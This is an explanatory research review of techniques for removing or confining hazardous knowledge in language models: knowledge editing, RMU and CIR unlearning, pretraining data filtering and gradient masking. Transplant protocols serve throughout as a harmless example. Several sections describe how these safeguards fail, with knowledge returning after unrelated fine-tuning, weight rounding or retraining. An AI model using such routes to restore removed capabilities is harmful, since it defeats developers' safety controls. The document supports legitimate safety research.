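Even if single facts are hard to locate, a model might handle procedures by a different mechanism. The best evidence of a difference comes from training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines which documents a model relies on when it states a fact and which it relies on when it works out an answer.

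The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. This would take far too much computation, so the team estimated the influence instead. They calculated how a little more training on the document would change the model's weights, and how that would change the probability of the answer. They did this for five million documents and two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points.

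For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the answers were present elsewhere in the five million documents. The most influential documents for these questions tended to show the method instead. With the larger model, every question about slopes had at least one document in its top 100 that explained how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in computer code.

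The models also relied on mostly different documents for each fact, but on many of the same documents for questions that needed the same calculation. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a general method from many examples rather than looking up answers. The researchers could examine only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it, though the team gives good reasons to think this unlikely. The estimates of each document's influence also treat attention as fixed, and the study covers only three easy kinds of mathematics.

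The procedures in this study, such as calculating a slope, apply the same method to different numbers, so someone who has seen many examples can solve a new one. A transplant protocol also includes drug doses, which cannot be worked out from the doses of other drugs. A model would probably have to learn each dose from documents that state it, as it learns the height of Everest. The study suggests that models learn general methods differently from specific facts, but much operational detail consists of specific facts. The study also does not show where in the weights knowledge is stored, because it examines only where that knowledge comes from.

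Another possible sign of a separate store is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, discovered. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a model will usually supply its opposite. The team found that a few attention heads carry most of the information about which task the examples show. They averaged each head's output over many such prompts and added the averages together:

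function vector = average output of head 1 + average output of head 2 + …

In GPT-J, ten attention heads were enough to build the vector. When the team added it to the model's internal state on a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, on questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

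Todd and colleagues describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure rather than the stored procedure itself. It works best in the early and middle layers and has little effect in the late ones, which suggests that later layers still have to carry out the task. One of the six tasks is to name a country's capital, so the same mechanism can call up a memorised fact. Deleting the vector might make a task harder to request, but would leave the knowledge the task uses in place. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method from examples to written instructions, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) presents a way to extract the vectors with one run per prompt.

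### Other divisions inside models

Some researchers have used ideas from neuroscience to look for other divisions in models. In the human brain, the regions that process language seem largely separate from those that handle reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division in five models with two to eight billion weights. They used five "formal" tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five "functional" ones, such as tracking which object is in which box. For each task they found a circuit, meaning a small part of the model that can do the task almost as well as the whole model.

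They measured the overlap between two circuits as the connections they share divided by all the connections in either. The median overlap was 0.11 both between formal and functional tasks and between pairs of functional tasks, and only slightly higher, at 0.15, between pairs of formal tasks. Each task seems to use mostly its own connections, with no distinct region for either group. However, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did better on other functional tasks. Different connections may do similar work, which would fit the several paths that Hochman's team found.

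How Hanna and colleagues classified the tasks matters more for separating dangerous detail. They counted both naming a capital city and reasoning about numbers as functional. By that classification, everything a model knows about transplants is functional, from the law on organ sales to the order in which surgeons join the vessels.

Training experiments show a clearer separation between the machinery for recalling facts and the facts themselves. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. Their recall of facts about particular people then plateaued for a long time, while they developed attention circuits that could connect a name with its attributes. They learned the individual facts only after these circuits formed. Previous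 work places those facts mainly in the feed-forward blocks. When the team gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

The model uses the same circuits to recall facts about every person in the data, so disabling them would damage recall in general. The facts were also not neatly separate from each other. When Zucchet and colleagues took a trained model and taught it facts about new people, it quickly lost facts about the earlier ones.

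Some researchers have tried to separate facts from abstract skills by changing the order of training. According to *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models ordinarily learn the two together, so they become entangled. The paper proposes training on abstract, structured data first and ordinary text later. An earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), reports that such data produces identifiable structures for reasoning. But "procedural" in these papers refers to the output of simple algorithms and artificial languages, not to practical instructions such as those for surgery. A model could develop an excellent module for abstract reasoning and still learn every surgical protocol in its later training.

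A model may also hold the same knowledge in more than one form. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish memorised facts from the compact circuits that sometimes replace them when a model learns a rule connecting the facts. They stress that simpler mechanisms usually persist beside more sophisticated ones, so removing a memorised detail might leave a rule that produces it. A model can also sometimes infer a missing detail from facts scattered through its training text, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

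### Models can recall instructions like any other text

A separation of recall from reasoning is not a separation of topic knowledge from written instructions. A model can recall "surgeons usually join the vein before the artery" in the same way as "most countries forbid the sale of kidneys". Both are statements in its training text, and neither requires any reasoning to repeat. The divisions that researchers have found or looked for mostly put the two kinds of knowledge on the same side:

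| Division | General knowledge of transplants | A written transplant protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or reasoning | Mostly recall | Mostly recall, with reasoning to adapt it to a patient |
| Formal or functional | Functional | Functional |
| Task trigger or content | Content | Content |
| Recall machinery or stored facts | Stored facts | Stored facts |

The partial exception is judgement, the level of knowledge that includes adapting a plan and working out why something has failed. To diagnose why a transplanted kidney has stopped producing urine, a model has to combine facts about the patient with general medical knowledge, and it may use some of the same mechanisms it uses for other reasoning. Removing those mechanisms would be a poor solution, because the model also needs them to answer a patient who asks whether to join the transplant waiting list.

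The experiments that looked inside models used short prompts with simple answers, often a single word, and none traced a twenty-step procedure. Models may still store long sequences differently from isolated facts, which could make the two easier to separate. To find out, researchers could trace the general facts and detailed instructions for one harmless subject in the same model and measure how much the two rely on the same weights. Without knowing which weights hold each kind of knowledge, a developer has to define the two kinds by example, with a forget set and a retain set, and use an algorithm to select which weights to change.

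## Editing and unlearning a trained model

Knowledge editing and unlearning both change the weights of a trained model. Editing usually corrects a single fact, such as an outdated answer about which team a footballer plays for. Unlearning targets a whole body of knowledge, such as one person's private details or a large part of virology.

Researchers usually judge editing and unlearning by asking the altered model questions, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the method erased the knowledge from the weights or only suppressed it. Suppression may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. It is a bigger problem for an open-weight model, because other people will train it further, which may restore the knowledge.

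### Telling erasure from suppression

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a transplant protocol, and a law firm then fine-tunes the model on tax cases. If the model can now give the order in which surgeons join the vessels, it didn't learn this from the tax cases, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights. More generally, if knowledge returns after training that doesn't teach it, the unlearning only suppressed it. If the knowledge doesn't return, the result is less conclusive, because some other training might still bring it back.

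The test needs a control, since further training can raise a score for other reasons. Researchers can give the original model the same training and measure how much its score rises. They also have to account for better guessing. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined 28 computer-security questions from WMDP after unlearning and retraining a model. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the model's accuracy had risen, compared with 14% of the other seven. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have come from the model getting better at multiple-choice tests.

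Compression is another test, and it requires no training. Before release, companies commonly round each weight to one of 16 levels to save memory. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and then compressed the resulting models. When a method had caused substantial forgetting by adjusting the weights directly, compression restored five to seven percentage points of the lost accuracy (the abstract and introduction give different figures). Since rounding adds no knowledge of biology, the knowledge behind that recovery must have been suppressed rather than removed.

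Compression can undo unlearning because the methods spread tiny changes over billions of weights. The typical change was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap between rounding levels, so rounding gave most weights the same values they would have had without unlearning. The methods whose effects survived compression had mostly done very little beforehand, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.6 points.

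Sadhu and colleagues also propose a way to look for erasure inside the model. They estimate how much each of the connections behind an answer contributes to it, before and after unlearning, and calculate:

divergence = sum of |contribution before − contribution after| ÷ sum of |contribution before|

A value near 0 means that the connections still work as they did, so the model is probably suppressing the answer somewhere else. A value near 1 means that they no longer work that way, but the team acknowledges that general damage to the model also raises the value. Because most facts seem to have a second retrieval path, a high value for one set of connections doesn't rule out another set that still works.

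### Rewriting one fact

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published together with their causal tracing experiments. It treats a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle), and replaces the object. To make the model answer "Paris" instead, ROME changes one table of weights, W, in one feed-forward block. The table turns a key, which represents the subject, into a value, which carries information about it. The edit has three steps:

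1. **Find the key.** The program runs the model on the words "Space Needle" after 50 short random pieces of text and averages the activity at the last token of the name. The average is the key, k*.
2. **Find the new value.** The program searches for an output, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. **Change the table.** The program alters W just enough for k* to produce v*.

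The formula for the last step is:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output the table currently gives. C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the change in directions that are common among those keys.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives a simpler version without C, which makes the side effects easier to see. In that version, the edit changes the output for any other key k by:

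(v* − Wk*) × (k* · k) ÷ (k* · k*)

Suppose k* is (2, 1), so that k* · k* is 5. If another subject has the key (1, −2), its product with k* is 0, and the edit has no effect on it. If the key is (1, 1), the product is 3, and the subject receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle. An edit therefore changes other subjects least when none of them has a key similar to k*.

ROME reliably changes the facts it targets. In a test on 10,000 facts, it raised the rate at which GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. Plain fine-tuning reached 99.6% on the exact question. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight can move reached 92.3%, but only 47.2% when the question was reworded. ROME's edits generally hold when a question is reworded in the same language, but not necessarily when it is translated. Sondej and Yang cite an earlier investigation in which an edit about "cheese"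 did not carry over to "fromage".

### Linked facts do not follow

Facts depend on one another, so changing one should change others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects. Some edits have few ripple effects, but moving Rome from Italy to France would affect the country the Colosseum is in, the language people speak in the city and much else.

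The team built a benchmark of 5,000 edits with questions about facts up to two steps away. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling and then checks six things:

- whether the sibling now has Prince as a sibling;
- whether the model can name the profession of Prince's siblings;
- whether it can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince;
- whether the edit also holds for "Prince Rogers Nelson";
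- whether Prince still has the sister he had before;
- whether his mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact reliably but did poorly on most of the six checks. Larger models handled the ripple effects better, while edits to famous subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights worked best, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to remove knowledge from the model.

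The study was about replacing facts, but its result also poses a problem for removing them. A developer might edit a model so that it no longer answers that surgeons join the vein first. If the edit does not change linked facts, the model may still answer that they join the artery second, and anyone can infer from this that the vein comes first. To remove the fact properly, the developer would have to find everything that implies it.

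### Why a procedure is not a triplet

Some operational details fit the triplet form. For example, the dose of an anti-rejection drug has a subject (the drug), a relation (the starting dose) and an object (the amount). ROME could in principle make a model give the wrong dose, which would sometimes matter because a single number may be all that someone is missing.

A whole protocol is hard to express as triplets. "Kidney transplant, includes, joining the vein" is a valid triplet, but it omits the step's order, timing and reason. A developer could add more triplets to say that one step follows another, but would then need dozens of edits that agree with each other, which the ripple-effect study found to be unreliable. Troubleshooting advice is even harder to express. "If the new kidney suddenly stops producing urine, check the catheter before you suspect the kidney" contains a condition, an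 action and a priority, and it has no obvious subject whose name could serve as the key, since a nurse may describe the problem in many ways.

In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) try to remove a whole concept rather than chosen sentences. They define a concept as every knowledge triplet that includes its name. They acknowledge that covering only such triplets is a limitation, and leave procedural knowledge, such as bomb-making, for future work.

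One unlearning method prompts the model to list facts about the target as triplets (subject, relation, object), keeps those that the original model's answers confirm, and trains the model not to produce them. It repeats these steps as the model changes, to find facts that remain. For Harry Potter, success means that the model no longer answers "Hogwarts" when asked where he studied, or "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort.

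Applied to a hazardous field, this method would remove the wrong knowledge. The triplets that contain the name "kidney transplant" are mostly topic knowledge, such as what the operation treats and when surgeons first succeeded. Much of the surgical detail never mentions the name, because a manual on joining small blood vessels doesn't have to mention transplants. A model could therefore lose its general knowledge of transplants and keep much of the technique.

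### RMU, the method published with WMDP

To unlearn a whole domain, researchers mostly use methods that work from a forget set and a retain set, which can contain any kind of text, including protocols. The standard baseline is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test. RMU disrupts the model's internal state whenever the model reads text like the forget set, so that later layers can't process the text properly. It doesn't search for individual facts to remove.

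Fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The loss in RMU has two terms:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

forget term = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

retain term = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

M_new(t) is the list of numbers that represents token t at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and M_old(t) is the same list in an untouched copy. The vertical bars mean the length of the difference between two lists. The direction u is chosen at random and then kept fixed, and c sets how far to push along it. The forget term is small when hazardous text produces the meaningless state c·u, and the retain term is small when ordinary text produces the same state as in the untouched copy. α sets the weight of the retain term.

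Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgical passage produces the state (1, 2), c·u is (6, 8) and α is 100. The forget term starts at 5² + 6² = 61, and the retain term at 0. A change to the weights that moves the surgical state to (5, 7) cuts the forget term to 2. If it also shifts each number in the state for ordinary text by 0.1, the retain term is 0.02, which adds 2, and the total loss falls from 61 to 4. If it shifts them by 1, the retain term is 2, which adds 200, and training would push the weights back.

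Li and colleagues changed only the feed-forward weights in three neighbouring layers. They found that the effect came from making the numbers in the state very large rather than from the direction, so a random direction works. They applied RMU to biology and computer security but not to chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
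|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU's 2024 results were much better than those of earlier methods. On Zephyr-7B, the best of three rival methods left the biology score at 43.8% and cut MMLU to 51.2%. RMU reduced scores on the hazardous topics nearly to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU by one or two points, although the loss of knowledge close to the hazard was greater than this average suggests.

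To look for suppressed knowledge, the team also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' internal states. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. This was weak evidence that the knowledge had been erased, because a simple classifier can miss knowledge that the model holds in a more complicated form.

Li and colleagues wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the computer-security forget set, its performance recovered, and they concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open models. But the fine-tuning taught the removed material again, so the result does not show whether the old knowledge returned or the model learned it afresh.

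### The rebound

Jin, Ma and colleagues come much closer to answering this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026). They applied RMU and eight other unlearning methods to three current open models. They then gave every model the same ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. The table shows the biology results for RMU.

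| Model | Original | After RMU | After RMU and fine-tuning | Original after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 78.8% |

RMU lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 39.1 points, while its MMLU score stayed at 82.4%. The fine-tuning then restored 34.2 of those points, or about 87%. It restored 97% of the lost points on Intern-S2 and about 64% on Gemma 4.

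The higher score probably doesn't come from new learning, because the fine-tuning text contained no life-science material and the same training raised the original Qwen3.5's score by less than one point. Guessing can't explain it either, because always choosing the longest option scores only 46% on these questions. Qwen3.5 scored slightly below that just after RMU, at 44.1%, so it may have had very little usable knowledge at that point. Most of the knowledge the test measures must have stayed in the weights, even though the score after RMU didn't reflect it.

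Scores also rebounded for the other methods that removed a lot of knowledge without ruining the model. PDU cut Qwen3.5's biology score to 47.8%, but the score rose to 81.8% after the fine-tuning. NPO's result was stable, at 76.4% before the fine-tuning and 76.0% after, but it had removed little to begin with. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, lowered the biology score to 25.0%, but it also reduced MMLU to 28.1%, so the model had lost nearly everything else as well.

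The computer security score rebounded less. RMU cut it from 57.6% to 27.5% in Qwen3.5, and fine-tuning raised it only to 40.6%. The reason is unclear, but the smaller rebound isn't a sign of cleaner erasure, since the team had removed life-science text from the training data but did not report removing text on computing.

Jin and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because they were testing their own method, which moves hazardous knowledge into a removable part of the model. But they tuned each rival method with a search that followed its original paper, and a separate run of RMU with different settings showed the same pattern: its score fell to 41.6% and then returned to 78.8%. They also cite a 2024 study by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland, which had already found that fine-tuning on unrelated data restores removed knowledge. They conclude that developers should measure a model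 as delivered, after all other training, and this seems right whichever method one prefers.

### The case for better targeting

Sondej and Yang agree that knowledge removed by existing methods comes back, but they attribute this to poor targeting. Many changes to a model would make it less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It could lose the fact, the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that an answer follows "is". The developer wants it to lose only the fact. Later training on almost any text will repair damage to common words and grammar, which also restores the answer.

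To see how common such damage is, they compared the weight changes that unlearn different facts in a small Llama model. By this measure, unlearning the capital of France disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target, and "Salt contains sodium" 10% as strongly. It disrupts the Portuguese sentence for the target fact only 4% as strongly. The unlearning mostly affected sentences that looked like the target and had little effect on the same fact worded differently.

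Their remedy is a method called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). In ordinary training, the change to a table of weights is the product of the signals that enter it and the error signals that come back. CIR first removes from both whatever is common to many texts, on the assumption that common patterns have nothing to do with a particular fact. It subtracts the average pattern and then the main ways in which signals vary, 24 for the incoming signals and 36 for the error signals. To remove one pattern p, with length 1, from a signal a, it calculates:

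a′ = a − (a · p)p

If a is (5, 1) and the common pattern is (1, 0), removing the component of a along that pattern leaves (0, 1). For a sentence about which vessel surgeons join first, the common patterns might represent English grammar and surgery in general, and the remainder would be closer to the fact.

The researchers tested CIR, an unlearning method, on Llama 3.1 8B with 112 biology and 165 computer-security questions. To limit side effects, they stopped the unlearning once the model's error on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%. Neither of the two rival methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point at that limit, so the researchers let the error rise by 3% for those methods. They then trained each model on other facts from the same field and measured how much of the drop in accuracy remained. The remaining drop from CIR was 80 times that of the better rival in biology and 30 times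 in computer security.

These ratios make CIR's advantage sound larger than it is, because they compare it with a reduction close to zero. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so if CIR's reduction was 80 times larger, the rival's was at most 1.25 points. After a weaker version of CIR that didn't train on retained text, the models still scored 51% in biology and 41% in computer security, well above chance. The full version of CIR did better. The study didn't compare CIR with RMU.

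The more useful finding may be that side effects and rebound are linked. Across 50 unlearning runs, what a model lost before its general error rose by 0.1% stayed lost, while later losses were usually reversible. Continuing CIR until the error had risen by 1% produced almost no further lasting removal. If this holds elsewhere, a developer who sees any general damage during unlearning has reason to suspect that the removal won't last.

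But CIR has so far removed only short facts. Sondej and Yang started from a question set that excluded tests of skill, dropped every question whose answer was 60 characters or longer, and wrote three simple sentences for each remaining fact. Each fact takes less than three seconds of processor time, so the obstacle to removing many more is the lack of suitable text. Existing forget sets consist mostly of harmless sentences. Experts would have to write better sentences for many thousands of facts, and they could not safely publish that text.

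CIR may also suit some kinds of operational knowledge better than others. A dose is specific and rare, so CIR should be able to isolate it. Working out why a transplanted kidney has stopped producing urine depends on general medical reasoning, which CIR may not remove because it is designed to preserve patterns common to many texts. Sondej and Yang expect a similar problem with tendencies such as deceptiveness. They also found that the choice of loss matters, since one version stopped the model from producing an answer but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question.

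### Different objectives for different content

A single method may not be able to remove every kind of content. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) note that developers already use different training objectives to make a model follow instructions, refuse requests or write in a certain style. They argue that unlearning objectives should vary too, because models represent different kinds of content differently.

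An objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2–3%. Toxicity had a different internal signature at different depths of the model, so a second objective was designed to act on several layers at once. It reduced toxic language by 6–24%.

One method for removing dangerous knowledge modifies RMU to control only the direction of the internal state, not its size, and adjusts α automatically during training. The evaluation multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for general ability, both corrected for guessing. On Mistral-7B, the modified method scored 0.43, the original RMU 0.40, and the unaltered model 0.28. On Qwen2.5-7B, the modified method scored only 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the unaltered model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored zero, which was worse than the unaltered model.

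The toxicity result supports the general argument, but Atil and colleagues did not apply it to the division that matters for hazardous fields, between factual and procedural information. They treat both as dangerous knowledge, with a single objective. Someone could use harmless material, such as transplant protocols, to test whether doses, sequences of steps and troubleshooting advice each need their own objective.

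A better objective would still have to work on whatever the model learned in pretraining, and how the training text presented the facts seems to affect how well they can be removed. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and then tried to remove 100 of the facts. They varied only the text that stated the facts. Unlearning worked better when the text stated each fact in several differently worded sentences. It worked much less well when paragraphs mixed facts to be removed with facts to be kept, as in a short biography that gives a man's birthplace, job and children.

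Technical writing often mixes explanation and operational detail in the same paragraph. A surgical paper may explain why cold protects a donated kidney in one sentence and give the temperature in the next. Wu and colleagues tested two simple unlearning methods on facts that models had learned in fine-tuning, so the effect they found may be weaker or stronger for facts learned in pretraining. They recommend separating the two kinds of material in the training text, which a developer can do only before training the model on it.

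## Leaving the knowledge out of training or confining it to a removable part

A developer who doesn't want a model to learn how to perform a transplant can leave surgical manuals out of its training text. The model then has nothing to unlearn, and fine-tuning it on tax cases can't restore knowledge it never had. But before training, the developer has to choose which of hundreds of millions of documents to exclude, and changing that choice means training another model. Some researchers have therefore tried to train a model on everything while confining its knowledge of one subject to a part of the weights that the developer can delete.

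### Filtering documents

To test filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on a full collection of web text and the others on filtered versions of it. Each model read 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a mixture with more specialist text.

The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms that another language model listed from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the collection. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to contain hazardous material. In the team's example, the classifier should reject a text that sets out steps for making a pathogen but keep advice to cover your cough. The second stage is therefore meant to do something close to separating operational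 knowledge from topic knowledge.

The "strong" filter skips that stage and drops every document the list catches. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. The "weak" filter treats the pretraining text the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions therefore filtered mostly by matching words, which can't distinguish a protocol from a leaflet. For transplants, a list containing "graft" and "rejection" would drop both the surgical manual and the page that tells patients why they need their drugs. The classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

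O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The filtered models performed at chance when the test measured each answer separately. When they saw the four options together, they scored above chance but still below the unfiltered model. The team found no loss of ability outside biology, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

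More importantly, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training on the forget set, the text the filter was meant to exclude, as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The team ran this training for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' biology scores at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal state much as RMU does. Scores also rebound after ordinary fine-tuning in models treated with RMU, so the lack of any rise in the filtered models is good evidence that filtering leaves little suppressed knowledge behind.

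O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They expect collecting good training text to be harder. Their experiment was also limited, because the models were not trained to follow instructions and the questions were all multiple choice. The unfiltered model scored only 50%, so it had much less knowledge to lose than current models that score above 80%.

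Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later disputed the durability result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can disappear or reverse without any change in the knowledge either model contains at release. Their test was short, with three runs per model, but the result means that relearning speed is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge is missing.

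### Finer and coarser filters

Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On test documents written by a language model, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of rules and asking it to judge each document worked best, but this was too expensive for a whole training collection. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, did almost as well.

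The team then used the small model first and the larger one as a second check. Models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. A classifier meant to filter out only operational detail could likewise apply that distinction well to clear examples and badly to real web pages.

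With the small model alone, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing fell by a third. The absolute drop was 2.9 percentage points, and even without filtering the model showed little knowledge of the material. Scores on harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

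Both studies kept or dropped whole documents, which often mix explanation with operational detail. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces them in the input. The aim was to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

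At the largest size, the model with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computation. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology. The token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

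In principle, a token filter could remove the temperature from a paper on preserving kidneys and leave the explanation of why cold helps. But the filter in this experiment targeted all of medicine, so it removed the explanation too. The experiment shows that filters can work on individual phrases, but leaves open whether a classifier could recognise the phrases that matter to someone carrying out a task.

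Training can also combine filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered text and periodically trained it to get worse at medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a one-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

### How gradient masking works

If a filter misses a surgical manual, the model learns from it as it would from any other document. Gradient masking is meant to limit the damage from such mistakes, and also lets the developer keep a version of the model that has the knowledge.

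In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. That number is the weight's gradient, and the algorithm moves the weight a small distance in the opposite direction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights a piece of text can change. In the simplest form, this means multiplying each gradient by a mask:

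new weight = old weight − rate × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 if the text may update the weight and 0 if it may not. Suppose a model has one general weight of 2.0 and one weight of 0.5 that the developer has reserved for text about surgery. The learning rate is 0.1, and a surgical passage produces gradients of 3 and −4. Ordinary training would change the weights to 1.7 and 0.9. With a mask of 0 on the general weight and 1 on the reserved weight, they become 2.0 and 0.9, so the passage changes only the reserved weight. The developer can delete what was stored there by setting that weight to zero after training.

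The whole network still processes the passage, so the general weights can handle grammar and common words, and the reserved weights need to store only what is specific to surgery.

### SGTM and mislabelled text

Shilov and colleagues, a team largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), published in December 2025. It sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently:

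- Text with a hazardous label changes only the reserved weights.
- Text with a harmless label runs through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to do without them.
- Text with no clear label changes all the weights, as in ordinary training.

The reserved part is small. In each layer, it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 feed-forward neurons.

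To test the effect of missing labels, the team trained models of up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked into the general weights. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

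This is probably because the reserved weights became good at Spanish early in training. The models then used mainly those weights to process unlabelled Spanish text, and training on that text mostly changed the same weights. The team's gradient measurements support this explanation. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

A second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they contained natural mistakes. For comparison, the team trained two models on filtered text, one without the biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM removed more biology than either filter at any given level of general ability, and it kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the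 stricter filter lost. It needed about 5 or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

When the team retrained the models on biology, the SGTM model took 350 steps to match an ordinary model. The model trained with the strict filter also took 350 steps, the one trained with the weaker filter took 325, and the RMU model took only 50. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as the original training text contained, so the SGTM model was close to learning the subject from scratch.

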